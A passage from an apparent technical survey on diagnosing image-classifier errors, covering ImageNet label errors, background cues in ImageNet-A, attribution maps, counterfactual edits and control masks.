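Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images. Seven annotators trained for the task drew boxes around the objects from ImageNet classes that stand out at first glance. They found multiple valid labels in 33.3% of the images, compared with 21.6% for Tsipras and colleagues and 14.9% in another earlier effort. The share depends on how thoroughly annotators search. The team first asked the annotators to find every object, but dropped this instruction when the annotators began labelling things only a few dozen pixels across.

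About 12% of the official labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. The table gives the size of each group and the accuracy of two models measured against the new labels. EVA-02 is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, and GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI that accepts text and images.

| What the image shows | Images | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
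|---|---|---|---|
| One class, official label right | 28,685 | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| One class, official label wrong | 2,763 | 35.6% | 46.1% |
| Several classes, official label among them | 15,279 | 96.7% | 80.6% |
| Several classes, official label not among them | 1,387 | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | not scored | not scored |

EVA-02 is almost as accurate on images with several classes as on those with one when the official label is right. About two thirds of its errors fall on the 4,150 images where the official label is wrong. Some of these images are hard, but EVA-02 also seems to have learned how ImageNet tends to be labelled. It matched the official label on 91.3% of all scored images. Its correct answers on the other images explain only some of those matches, so it must have given the same wrong answer as the official label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150. Anyone who judges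 the network by the official labels will never examine these mistakes, because they are counted as correct.

Comparing regions would not reveal most wrong labels. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) sorts ImageNet's label errors into four types. The label may name something that isn't there, leave out other objects, belong to a similar class, or be too broad or too narrow. A label that leaves out an object is the most likely of the four to put the model region in an unexpected place. One photograph that Volkov and colleagues corrected has the official label "Saharan horned viper". They traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and concluded that the snake is a sidewinder, a species that looks nearly the same. If a network predicts "sidewinder", its map will probably cover the snake, as a person would expect, and only an expert could tell that the label is wrong.

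Overlapping class definitions have the same effect. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the dataset's problems. For example, ImageNet has one class for African elephants and another, "tusker", for any animal with tusks. A network that answers "tusker" for an African elephant is basing its answer on the right animal and giving a correct name.

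The new labels are not final. An earlier round of labelling, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), covered 625 classes. In a case study from that work, annotators re-examined difficult images where the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from theirs. Volkov and colleagues report that the annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time.

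Label errors matter most to researchers who look for striking mistakes. Many of the images that every network gets wrong, which might be assumed to be the hardest, are mislabelled. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to examine the 1,892 images that all 66 networks in the study got wrong. Of those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object. Among the images that one ResNet-50 got wrong, 28% had a wrong label.

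### The mistakes that remain

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of experts review every remaining mistake of a few top models. The panel judged that in 298 of 676 apparent mistakes, the model's answer was correct or ambiguous, or the official label had a problem. It sorted the other 378 into four categories. The examples in the table come from Peychev and colleagues, and the last column shows where a faithful map for the wrong label would probably fall.

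| Category | Share | Example | Likely model region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar class | 64.0% | French horn called "cornet" | The labelled object |
| Object with no ImageNet class | 14.3% | Photograph labelled "coral reef" called "rock beauty", a fish | The unlisted object, here another species of fish |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | Photograph of a ski mask and mountains called "ski" | Something that often appears with the wrong class |
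| Unusual example | 7.9% | Oddly shaped whistle called "perfume" | The labelled object |

In about 72% of these mistakes, the network probably used the right object but gave it the wrong name. Comparing regions could help with the other 28%, where it may reveal an unlisted object or a misleading part of the scene. These shares come from highly accurate models and may be different for a network such as AlexNet, which makes many more mistakes.

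Reviewing mistakes by hand is too slow for large numbers of networks, so Peychev and colleagues wrote a program that assigns each error a cause. They applied it to 962 networks. The program checks the possible causes from least to most serious and stops at the first that fits.

1. If the answer means the same as the official label or includes it, as "tusker" includes "African elephant", count it as correct.
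2. If the answer names another object in the photograph, also count it as correct.
3. If the answer and a correct label belong to the same group of similar classes, call it a fine-grained error. The researchers defined 161 such groups by hand.
4. If the photograph resembles training images of the predicted kind of object, but a word outside ImageNet's list describes it better, blame the missing class. CLIP makes both judgements.
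5. If the expert panel marked the photograph as an unusual example, blame that.
6. If the answer and a correct label often appear together in other photographs, call it a spurious correlation. The program has a list of 1,019 such pairs.
7. Otherwise, call it an unexplained failure.

Missing labels accounted for up to 60% of a network's top-1 errors, and their share grew as networks became more accurate. Someone inspecting a modern network's errors may therefore spend more time on valid answers than on failures. Of the errors left after the first two steps, confusion between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of those on living things and up to 50% of those on artefacts. Spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the errors on artefacts for the best networks.

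The figure for spurious correlations is the least certain. For one vision transformer, the program agreed with the panel on 73.1% of the errors for which it found a cause. But of the 52 errors that the panel attributed to spurious correlations, the program put only seven in that category and left 23 unexplained. One likely reason is that its list of spurious correlations contains only pairs of ImageNet classes. ImageNet has a class for skis but none for a green pasture, so the program can't identify a pasture as the cause of an error. It also chooses the mildest explanation, so if a background leads a network to confuse two similar birds, the program may classify the error as fine-grained.

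The program infers the cause from labels alone and doesn't check which part of the photograph the network used. In the ski mask example, it uses the fact that skis often appear with one of the things in the picture. A map could show whether the evidence for "ski" came from the mask, the snow or the mountains.

### Backgrounds in ImageNet-A

Li, Li and colleagues (2021) computed maps in a study of backgrounds, *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They used ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Its creators wanted pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so they discarded every photograph that the network classified correctly or got wrong with low confidence. They then removed by hand those showing several of the 200 classes.

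Li, Li and colleagues compared the stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet with those in ImageNet-A and noticed that the animals in ImageNet-A were often smaller and their surroundings more cluttered. Some of the ImageNet-A stingrays were on a shore, whereas those in ImageNet are mostly in water. To see whether such backgrounds misled networks, the team picked 100 pictures at random and computed Grad-CAM maps for a ResNeXt-50 network. The network classified only six correctly. In about 70% of the errors, the highlighted area did not overlap with the object at all, as judged by eye.

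In one example, the network classified a stingray as a volcano with a probability of 0.88, and the map highlighted the area around the animal. It also classified a garter snake on stony ground as a stone wall, and a lynx on a wooden bridge as a park bench. When the correct label was the target class, the maps for the stingray and the snake highlighted the animals instead. The network had therefore found some evidence for both correct labels, although it gave "stingray" a probability of only 0.03 and "garter snake" only 0.0005.

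These maps are good evidence that backgrounds contributed to some of the errors, but the figure of 70% is hard to interpret. The network gave only six correct answers, too few to show whether the maps also tend to miss the object when the network is right. The objects are often small, so even a randomly placed region would frequently miss them. The figure also includes regions on other objects, which the network may have named correctly. The collection contains only photographs that a similar network misclassified, so it can't be used to estimate how often backgrounds cause errors in general. The panel's figure of 13.8% for spurious correlations comes from ordinary validation images and much stronger models.

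Label errors don't seem to be a larger problem in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet. Guo had one person label 200 ImageNet-A photographs without seeing any model's predictions. Of the 140 this person could decide on, 10% had a wrong label. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 (5.8%) of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels are wrong.

Li, Li and colleagues also tested whether networks do better when guided to regions likely to contain objects. They used Faster R-CNN, an object detector, which proposes boxes around possible objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. Its core, called the backbone, can be any of several classifiers. To get a single answer per photograph, they kept the most confident box for each class and chose the class with the highest confidence. In one photograph, the detector found an ant with a confidence of 0.13, and a breastplate and a bison with 0.06 each, so the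 answer was "ant".

The detectors received larger images than the classifiers normally do, so the team also retrained most of the classifiers on images of that size.

| Backbone | Classifier, 224 × 224 pixels | Classifier, 800 × 600 pixels | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 3.9% | 10.2% |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 6.2% | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 7.4% | 22.3% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2% | 15.3% | 22.2% |

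The networks marked "SE" have an added attention mechanism. It helps the classifiers but not the detectors, perhaps because it reduces the influence of the background much as a detector does.

ResNeXt-101's large gain, from 7.4% to 22.3%, may not be due to location alone. The detectors trained only on the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, so they had an easier task if the classifiers could still predict any of the 1,000 classes. Guo's results show that restricting the classes can greatly reduce errors. When Guo applied ImageNet-A's selection rule to validation images from the same 200 classes, a ResNet-50 that could predict any class failed on 6.9% of them, while one restricted to the 200 failed on only 2.3%.

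An experiment with EfficientNet-B7, a stronger convolutional network, gives clearer evidence. The team lacked the resources to train a detector around it, so they took the 20 most promising boxes from the ResNeXt-101 detector, had the ordinary EfficientNet classify each one, and used its most confident answer. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 45.7%. For a version with improved training, it rose from 44.7% to 54.0%, which they believed to be the best result for any model trained on ImageNet alone. According to Li, Li and colleagues, a larger EfficientNet that had also learned from images outside ImageNet had already scored 83.7%.

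### Cropping out the background

A detector also enlarges the object before classifying it, which may help as much as removing the background. To separate the two effects, ten volunteers drew boxes around the objects in ImageNet-A, and the team cut out the boxed regions. The team dropped 127 photographs that showed several classes or that the volunteers couldn't recognise even when told the label, including one labelled "ambulance" that contained no ambulance.

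ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2% when the team enlarged the crops to the usual input size, and to 16.9% when they kept the objects at roughly their size in the original photographs. Of the 25.2-point gain, the team attributes 16.9 points mainly to removing the background and the other 8.3 to enlarging the objects.

The first of these effects is probably overestimated, because ImageNet-A contains no photographs that this ResNet-50 classified correctly. The network's score therefore started at zero, and almost any change to the photographs could only raise it. Retraining the network on larger images raised the score to 3.9% without removing any background. Guo found that, for about 90% of the correctly labelled validation images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, at least one of 324 zoomed crops produced the right label. Success is much more likely with 324 attempts than with a single crop,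 but the result still shows how unstable such errors are. A fairer test would compare the volunteers' crops with random crops that keep the object and some of its background.

Networks that were not used to select the photographs were also more accurate on the enlarged crops. ResNeXt-101 rose from 5.9% to 34.8%, and the best EfficientNet from 44.7% to 59.6%. That EfficientNet still got about 40% of the crops wrong, so the objects themselves are often difficult. The team also built a harder set of 3,286 crops that ResNet-50 could not recognise, on which the same EfficientNet scored 49.6%. Two people who had studied the classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. ResNet-50 classified one red fox in this set as a flamingo, possibly because of the fox's unusual shape.

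On ordinary ImageNet photographs, cropping tends to make networks less accurate. When Volkov and colleagues cut out the largest labelled object in each image, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. When they expanded the boxes as far as possible without including any other labelled object, the crops covered 82% of the image on average, and EVA-02 scored 77.8%. Part of the loss comes from stricter scoring, since naming any object in the full photograph counts as correct, while a crop usually has only one. But EVA-02 did much better on the expanded crops than on tight crops of all the objects, where it scored 58.0%. An object's surroundings evidently help networks recognise it, so a model region that includes some background does not by itself indicate a problem.

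### Tracing a cue to the training images

A map can show that a network used the background, but not why the network associates that background with a particular class. The network learns that association from its training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a way to find which training images, and which parts of them, influenced a prediction.

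Their method starts from the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training reduces it by adjusting the weights, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction of the adjustment. The method compares the gradients for one training image and one test image:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{test}})\big)$$

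where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and each $z$ is an image with its correct label. If $S$ is positive, another training step on the training image would also improve the answer for the test image. If it is negative, the step would make that answer worse. In a network with only two weights, gradients of $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ give $S = -0.6$, so the training image is harmful. To find the part responsible, the method calculates how much $S$ changes with each pixel of the training image. This gives an attribution map of the training image for one particular test image.

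Bacha and George applied the method to a ResNet-18 that had labelled a sheep "dog". One of the two most influential training images shows a dalmatian, which looks rather like the sheep. The other shows a dog and a sheep together, and the map highlights the dog. An ordinary attribution map of the test image might have highlighted the sheep without explaining the error. The training images suggest that the network had learned to treat something about the sheep's appearance as evidence for a dog.

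To check the maps, the researchers kept only the most important pixels of a training image, took one more training step on it, and measured the loss on the test image. They did this for 1,000 pairs of small photographs. The loss fell by 0.08 on average when they kept the top 20% of the pixels and rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20%. When they kept 70% or more, there was no clear difference between top and random pixels. The maps therefore identify pixels that would matter in one further training step, which may not be the ones that mattered most during the original training.

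A second experiment shows how an ordinary comparison of regions can miss the cause of an error. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often called their sheep "cow". Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. The cause of the errors was the missing square, which no map of the test image could have highlighted. The usual measures would class these errors as confusers, because the model region was on the right animal, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network had trouble with the shape or colour of the sheep. The new maps highlighted the square in the training images.

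Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, describe cues in words instead. Their method, FaithTrace, starts with about 130 phrases for each answer. A language model writes 100 of them from the name of the predicted class, and a model that can also see the photograph writes the rest. FaithTrace then uses CLIP to work out how the network's internal features would have to change to match each phrase better, and calculates how much this change would raise the class score:

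$$I_c(t) = \nabla_z g_c(z)^\top \hat{v}_t$$

Here $z$ is the list of features the network computed from the photograph, $g_c$ turns these features into the score for class $c$, and $\hat{v}_t$ is the direction of the change for phrase $t$. The phrases with the highest values become the explanation.

In one photograph, a network mistook a jay for a little blue heron. To explain the mistake, two older methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which would suit many pictures of birds, while FaithTrace produced "wetland habitat". "Wetland habitat" scored 0.059. "Bird in motion" scored −0.009, which means that a change towards that phrase would slightly lower the network's score for the heron. Most of the training photographs of little blue herons show the birds in wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to associate the background with the species.

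The training photographs make it plausible that the wetland background led the network to mistake the jay for a heron, but the FaithTrace score does not establish this. Like a gradient map, FaithTrace measures the effect of a small change, not how much the wetland already contributed. The language model also writes most of the phrases from the class name alone, so it is likely to write "wetland habitat" for a heron whatever the photograph shows. FaithTrace did outperform the older methods on 100 misclassified images for each of five networks, but the scores used in that comparison were based on the same quantity that FaithTrace uses to choose its phrases. Testing whether the background caused this mistake would require putting the jay in front of a different background and running the network again.

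## Testing a diagnosis by comparing labels and editing the image

Moving the jay to a new background takes some work, and the edited photograph may mislead the network in new ways. An easier check is to compute a second map, for the correct label, and compare it with the map for the wrong label. Together, the maps suggest which edit to try.

### Two maps for one mistake

The maps for the two labels may highlight different regions, as in the earlier Grad-CAM example with the horns and the pointed ears. The obvious edit is to cover the region that supports the wrong label, such as the ox. That region can also be part of the background, as with the stingray that a network classified as a volcano.

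The maps for the two labels may also highlight the same region, which is likely when the classes look alike. Covering the animal would then remove the evidence for both labels without explaining the mistake. Knowing which details of the animal separate the two classes would be more useful, but attribution maps are often too coarse to show them. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, found that Grad-CAM's maps of bird photographs cover most of the bird and vary little across the most probable species. In their example, a network gave "cardinal" a probability of 0.76. The map showed that the evidence came from the bird, but not what distinguished it from a summer tanager, another red bird.

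Finally, the network may have found no evidence for the correct label. This is hard to see on a map because software usually rescales each map so that its highest value appears bright red, however small that value is. Even a map for "teapot" would have a bright spot somewhere on the wolf photograph. The raw class score is more informative. If covering the wolf lowers the "gray wolf" score from 8 to 3, the network was using the wolf as evidence. If the score starts at about 3 and hardly changes, the network missed the wolf, and covering the ox would probably produce a third label.

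The map for "teapot" serves as a check on the method. If it looks the same as the map for "ox", the method barely responds to the target class, so comparing labels will reveal nothing. Relevance propagation with the positive-only rule has this problem.

### Regions that two labels share

When both maps cover the same animal, one can look for parts of the animal that fit both classes. *Deliberative Explanations* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2019) automates this search. Its method returns a list of "insecurities", each of which is a region and the two classes it could belong to.

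1. Compute an attribution map for each class, and one more for a difficulty score, which estimates how hard the image is to classify.
2. At each location, keep the three classes with the highest attribution, chosen from the network's top five predictions.
3. For every pair of classes that appears together at some location, multiply the three maps.
4. Keep the locations where the product exceeds a threshold.

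The product in the third step is

$$m^{(a,b)}_{i,j} = m^{a}_{i,j} \cdot m^{b}_{i,j} \cdot m^{s}_{i,j}$$

where $m^a$ and $m^b$ are the maps for classes $a$ and $b$, and $m^s$ is the map for the difficulty score. Suppose a location has values of 0.6 and 0.5 for the two classes and 0.8 for difficulty. The product is 0.24. With 0.9 and 0.1 for the classes and the same difficulty, it is only 0.07, so strong support for one class can't make up for weak support for the other.

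The simplest difficulty score is 1 minus the highest class probability. Wang and Vasconcelos got better results from a second network trained alongside the classifier to predict which images are hard.

The two classes the method compares don't have to include the network's answer or the correct label. In a photograph of a glaucous gull, for example, the method marked the legs and belly as ambiguous between a California gull and a herring gull. All three species have buff legs and a plain white belly. The method also marked the bill and forehead as ambiguous between a western gull and a glaucous gull.

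To test the method, Wang and Vasconcelos showed online workers a region and pictures of five classes, and asked which two classes the region might belong to. The workers agreed with the method on 51.9% of its regions, compared with 26.3% of random crops of the same size. This suggests that people also find these regions ambiguous, which makes the regions plausible but doesn't show that they influenced the network's answer. Wang and Vasconcelos go further and take the result as a sign that the network deliberates somewhat as people do. The difficulty map may also matter less than they claim. On photographs of scenes, the average overlap with the truly ambiguous parts was 23.8% with the map and 23.3% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

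A region that supports both labels can explain why they were close, but explaining why the network chose the wrong one requires a region that supports that label and not the other. In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos compute maps that highlight what is informative for the predicted class but not for a second class that the user names. For the grey fox that several networks labelled "hyena", the user would name "grey fox" and get the parts that favoured "hyena". Reversing the classes gives the parts that favoured "grey fox". The cardinal and summer tanager classes differed mostly in the head.

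### Pixels that count against the correct label

A network may also miss a label because something in the photograph lowers that label's probability. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* describes a method for finding the pixels responsible. The method blurs part of the photograph through a mask of 28 by 28 cells, enlarged to the size of the image. Over 200 steps, it adjusts the mask to raise the probability of a chosen label while keeping the blurred area small and the mask smooth.

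At first, the search found a different mask each time it ran on the same photograph. According to the paper, softmax may be the cause, because a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. In the earlier example, scores of 9 for "ox" and 8 for "gray wolf" gave the wolf a probability of 27%. Two quite different edits can raise that figure, one by increasing the wolf's score and the other by lowering the ox's.

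| Edit | Score for "ox" | Score for "gray wolf" | Probability of "gray wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 | 27% |
| Remove evidence for the ox | 4 | 8 | 98% |
| Remove something that hid the wolf | 9 | 10 | 73% |

In the second row, the network's evidence for the wolf hasn't changed, but someone who looks only at the probability could conclude that the edit made the wolf easier to recognise.

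The paper separates the two effects by adding a term to the search. One version favours masks that raise the target class's own score, and the other favours masks that lower the scores of other classes. For a photograph with the target class "mobile home", the first version blurred the windows and the second blurred parts of a truck. For another photograph, VGG-19 (a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16) gave "tusker" a probability of 72.1%. With "African elephant" as the target class, the first version blurred the tip of the tusk. The paper infers that the network uses tusk length to distinguish the two classes. This would explain why the network favoured "tusker", although both names can be correct for the same animal.

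On 1,000 random ImageNet images, blurring less than 4% of the pixels removed 45% to 49% of the gap between the target class's original probability and 1. But the target class was the network's own top answer, so these figures don't measure how well the search works for a label the network missed. The test also included no random masks for comparison, and a search that tries to raise a probability will often find a way.

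### Masking, cropping and swapping regions

The simplest edit is to mask the suspected distractor with a baseline value. Cropping to the labelled object removes everything else, so it can show that something outside the crop mattered but not what. Cropping also enlarges the object, which partly explains the gains on ImageNet-A.

Neither edit helps much when the cause is a detail of the labelled object itself. Covering the grey fox's body, for example, would leave little to classify. A third option is to replace a region with the matching region from another photograph, as Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) do in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. They start with a query image and choose a second photograph that the network already assigns to the class they want it to give instead. They then look for a region in each image such that replacing the query's region with the one from the second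 photograph pushes the network's answer towards that class. They call the second photograph a "distractor image", but here "distractor" does not mean an object that causes a mistake.

For the fox, the second photograph would be one that the network correctly labels "grey fox". If replacing only the muzzle changed "hyena" to "grey fox", then something about the original muzzle was preventing the correct label. Goyal and colleagues also tried the method as a teaching aid. People learning to tell bird species apart did better when they saw these swaps as well as ordinary training examples.

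An unconstrained search may replace a muzzle with a paw, which could change the label but wouldn't make sense to a person. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires both regions to show the same part of the object. It also takes regions from several photographs of the other class, so that the result depends less on a single photograph and needs fewer replacements. By the paper's measure, the swaps were 27% more consistent in meaning than those of a competing method, and the search was about ten times faster. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) notes that such methods still treat every cell of the network's feature map as a candidate for replacement, even cells that are unlikely to matter.

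A generative model can also paint in new content. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, say that earlier methods of this kind changed the whole image, which made it hard to tell which change mattered. Their method changes only a region chosen in advance, which the user can draw by hand. This avoids covering the region with a grey rectangle and suits anyone who already suspects a particular region. However, the classifier guides the painting towards the new label, so almost any region might be enough to change the label if the model can paint a convincing wolf there. A changed label therefore shows that new content in the region can change the classifier's answer, but not that the original content caused the mistake.

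### Insertion and deletion curves

A single mask gives one before-and-after comparison, while insertion and deletion curves record a series of edits made in the order given by an attribution map. *RISE* (2018) introduced both curves as a measure of faithfulness.

Let $P_t$ be the $t$ highest-ranked regions, $a_t$ the area of the region added at step $t$, and $A$ the area of the image. The areas under the two curves are

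$$\text{Insertion} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{a_t}{A}\, f_c(x_{P_t}), \qquad \text{Deletion} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{a_t}{A}\, f_c(x_{\setminus P_t})$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The image $x_{P_t}$ shows only those $t$ regions, and $x_{\setminus P_t}$ shows everything else. Suppose the wolf photograph has four equal regions, and the map for "ox" ranks the ox first and the wolf last.

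| Regions added or removed | Probability of "ox", insertion | Probability of "ox", deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Area under the curve | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The last step of the insertion test shows the complete photograph, so the curve ends at the original probability of 0.73. It reached 0.91 before the wolf appeared, so the wolf was lowering the probability of "ox". It would also help to plot the probability of "gray wolf" on the same deletion test. If it climbs as soon as the ox disappears, the network already had evidence for the wolf while the ox was visible.

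The deletion test starts from the real photograph, while the insertion test starts from a black image unlike anything in the training data. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the photograph. That preference favors the paper's own attribution method, which does especially well on deletion, but the argument is sound for explaining a mistake. Explaining a mistake requires knowing what the network would have answered if one thing had been missing from the photograph, and the first steps of a deletion test come closest to showing that.

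Gu and colleagues ran both tests on 2,000 mistakes by the ResNet-101 whose insertion scores appeared earlier and 2,000 by each of two versions of CLIP. They ranked the regions by how strongly each supported the wrong label. In the table, the peak is the average of the highest points on the insertion curves.

| Network | Measure | RISE | Greedy search | PhaseWin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Insertion | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
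| | Deletion | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | Peak | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| CLIP, transformer | Insertion | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| | Deletion | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | Peak | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| CLIP, ResNet | Insertion | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| | Deletion | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | Peak | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

PhaseWin kept about 93% of the greedy search's insertion score for the wrong label, with 1.7 times fewer network runs. For the correct label, which the network had scored lower, it kept only 87%. Some of the gap between the two searches comes from photographs where a region's value early in the search poorly predicts its value later. These made up about 13% of the classification images, and without them the gap shrank to less than 2%. Both searches' lead over RISE is partly built in, for the reason given earlier.

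The peaks are more interesting for diagnosis. Every insertion curve ends with the complete photograph, so its peak is at least the network's original confidence in the wrong answer. With the plain gradient method, the average peak for ResNet-101 was 0.57, so the average original confidence was at most 0.57. The greedy search reached an average peak of 0.87 by leaving regions out. In many of these photographs, some regions probably lowered the network's confidence in the wrong answer, as the wolf did in the example, though an odd collage of the remaining regions could also have raised the figure.

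### From faulty filters to pixels

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, begin inside the network. They first look for the filters most responsible for a mistake and then for the pixels that affect those filters. For each weight $\theta_i$, they calculate how strongly a small change would affect the loss for the image and its correct label, ignoring the sign. They average this over the weights of each filter $k$ to get $\bar{s}_k$, then compare it with the same filter's values on the whole validation set:

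$$\hat{s}_k = \frac{\bar{s}_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the filter's mean and $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation. Without this step, filters in the early layers would always come first, because they affect the answer for almost every image. If a filter has a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.005, a value of 0.035 on the shark photograph described below gives $\hat{s}_k = 3$, which is unusually high.

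To check that these filters matter, the team switched them off in a ResNet-50 and reran it on the validation images it had misclassified. Switching off the top 100 lowered the network's confidence in the wrong label by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Switching off about 30 restored the correct label most often, but for only 12% of the images. Switching off more also disabled filters that the network needed.

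In another test, the team took one misclassified image at a time and adjusted the highest-ranked filters with a single training step. Adjusting 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total, fixed as many of these images as adjusting the whole network. It also helped with other images that had similar filter values more than adjusting random filters did. Those similar images often showed the same confusion. One group contained beagles and basset hounds photographed from above or with their legs out of view, which hides the main difference between the breeds.

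The last step leads back to the photograph. The team takes the ten highest-ranked filters and multiplies their values by 100 to create an exaggerated profile, $s'_F$. The pixel map shows how much a small change to each pixel would affect the distance between the real profile and the exaggerated one:

$$M_F = \big|\nabla_x D_C(\hat{s}, s'_F)\big|$$

where $D_C$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the relative sizes of the values in a profile and not on their overall level. Because of the absolute value, the map doesn't show whether a change would help or harm the network.

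Their main example is a photograph of a great white shark that the ResNet-50 classified as "killer whale". The map highlighted a seal and a boat, so the team first guessed that the network had mistaken the seal for a killer whale. Covering the seal lowered the probability of "killer whale" but did not change the label. When they covered all the most strongly highlighted areas, the label changed to "great white shark". Covering a person or a stretch of water, which the map had not highlighted, increased the network's confidence in the wrong label.

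Levin and colleagues then pasted the seal and the boat into 40 other shark photographs that the network had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by an average of 3.75%. They suggest that the network associates "killer whale" with a combination of sea animals and man-made structures, since similar structures often appear in ImageNet's photographs of killer whales. The effect is very consistent in direction but small. They report no test with an unrelated patch of the same size, so some of the rise could come from pasting anything at all.

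The seal example also shows why it helps to edit the image before settling on an explanation. The seal was only part of the cause, but a reader of the map could easily have taken it for the whole cause.

For a larger test, Levin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training images and examined its mistakes on the other half. They masked the highlighted pixels outside the box around the labelled object. On average, this significantly raised the probability of the correct label and significantly lowered that of the wrong label. Masking the same number of random pixels outside the box had no significant effect on either label (p = 0.85 and p = 0.70). This is good evidence that the effect depends on which pixels the maps highlight. However, the comparison was imperfect, because masking scattered pixels may leave an object recognisable when masking a solid patch of the same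 area would hide it.

The cause of a mistake can also lie inside the box, exactly where a person would look. In some photographs, masking a dog's ears or the spots on a ray led the network to the correct breed or species. Grad-CAM would not have singled out the ears or spots, because it tended to highlight the whole animal. Levin and colleagues selected these examples from mistakes where masking the top 5% of pixels raised the correct label's probability by at least 25%, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

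### An example with a control mask

In an invented example, a photograph with the official label "goose" shows a goose in a farmyard, with a collie on the left covering 12% of the image. A network classifies the photograph as "collie". Its map for "collie" covers the dog, and its map for "goose" covers the goose. The table gives the probabilities after three edits, each made with a grey mask of the same size and shape.

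| Version of the photograph | "Collie" | "Goose" | All other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Collie masked | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Patch of grass masked | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Goose masked | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Masking the collie restores the official label, while masking the grass changes almost nothing. The last row confirms that the network's evidence for "goose" came from the goose.

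The second row would be hard to interpret without the mask on the grass. The grey patch itself can change the answer, and many mistakes are unstable enough that a simple change, such as one of Guo's zoomed crops, can correct them. If masking the grass had also produced "goose", the collie would not be a convincing explanation.

One control mask could miss this by luck, so it is better to use many, each with the same shape and baseline value as the original. Suppose someone tries 20 random positions that avoid both animals. If the collie's position were no different from the others, masking it would have a 1 in 21 chance of causing the largest change. Grass is a fairly easy comparison because hiding it removes no object. Masking a wheelbarrow of similar size would be a stricter test, and would show whether removing any conspicuous object has the same effect.

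Even with good controls, a successful edit shows only that the network needed the collie's pixels to answer "collie". It doesn't show that the network really made a mistake, because there is a collie in the photograph. It also doesn't explain why the network answered "collie" rather than "goose". The dog may be larger or closer to the camera, or the network may have learned to recognise collies better than geese.

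The cue also remains unknown. The network may have relied on the dog's coat, its long muzzle or the combination of a dog and a farmyard, and the mask removes all of these together. Further edits can separate them, for example by blurring the coat while keeping the outline, or by pasting the collie onto a beach. Testing whether the same cue misleads the network elsewhere requires other photographs, so Levin and colleagues pasted their seal and boat into 40 of them.

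A failed edit is even less conclusive. Shitole and colleagues found that some images have more than one region that is sufficient for the same label. As with the seal and the boat, changing the answer may then require masking several regions at once, and the control has to mask the same number of regions, of the same size.

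## Comparing the regions that different architectures use

The comparison of AlexNet with VGG-16 used nine photographs. Later studies gave several networks the same hundreds or thousands of photographs and measured the size and overlap of the regions each network used. They found clear differences between architectures, which are the arrangements of layers and connections in the networks. It is harder to show that the architecture caused these differences, because the networks usually differ in their training as well, as VGG-16 and VGG-Face did, and an attribution method may work better on one architecture than on another.

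### Pixel sets from fifteen networks

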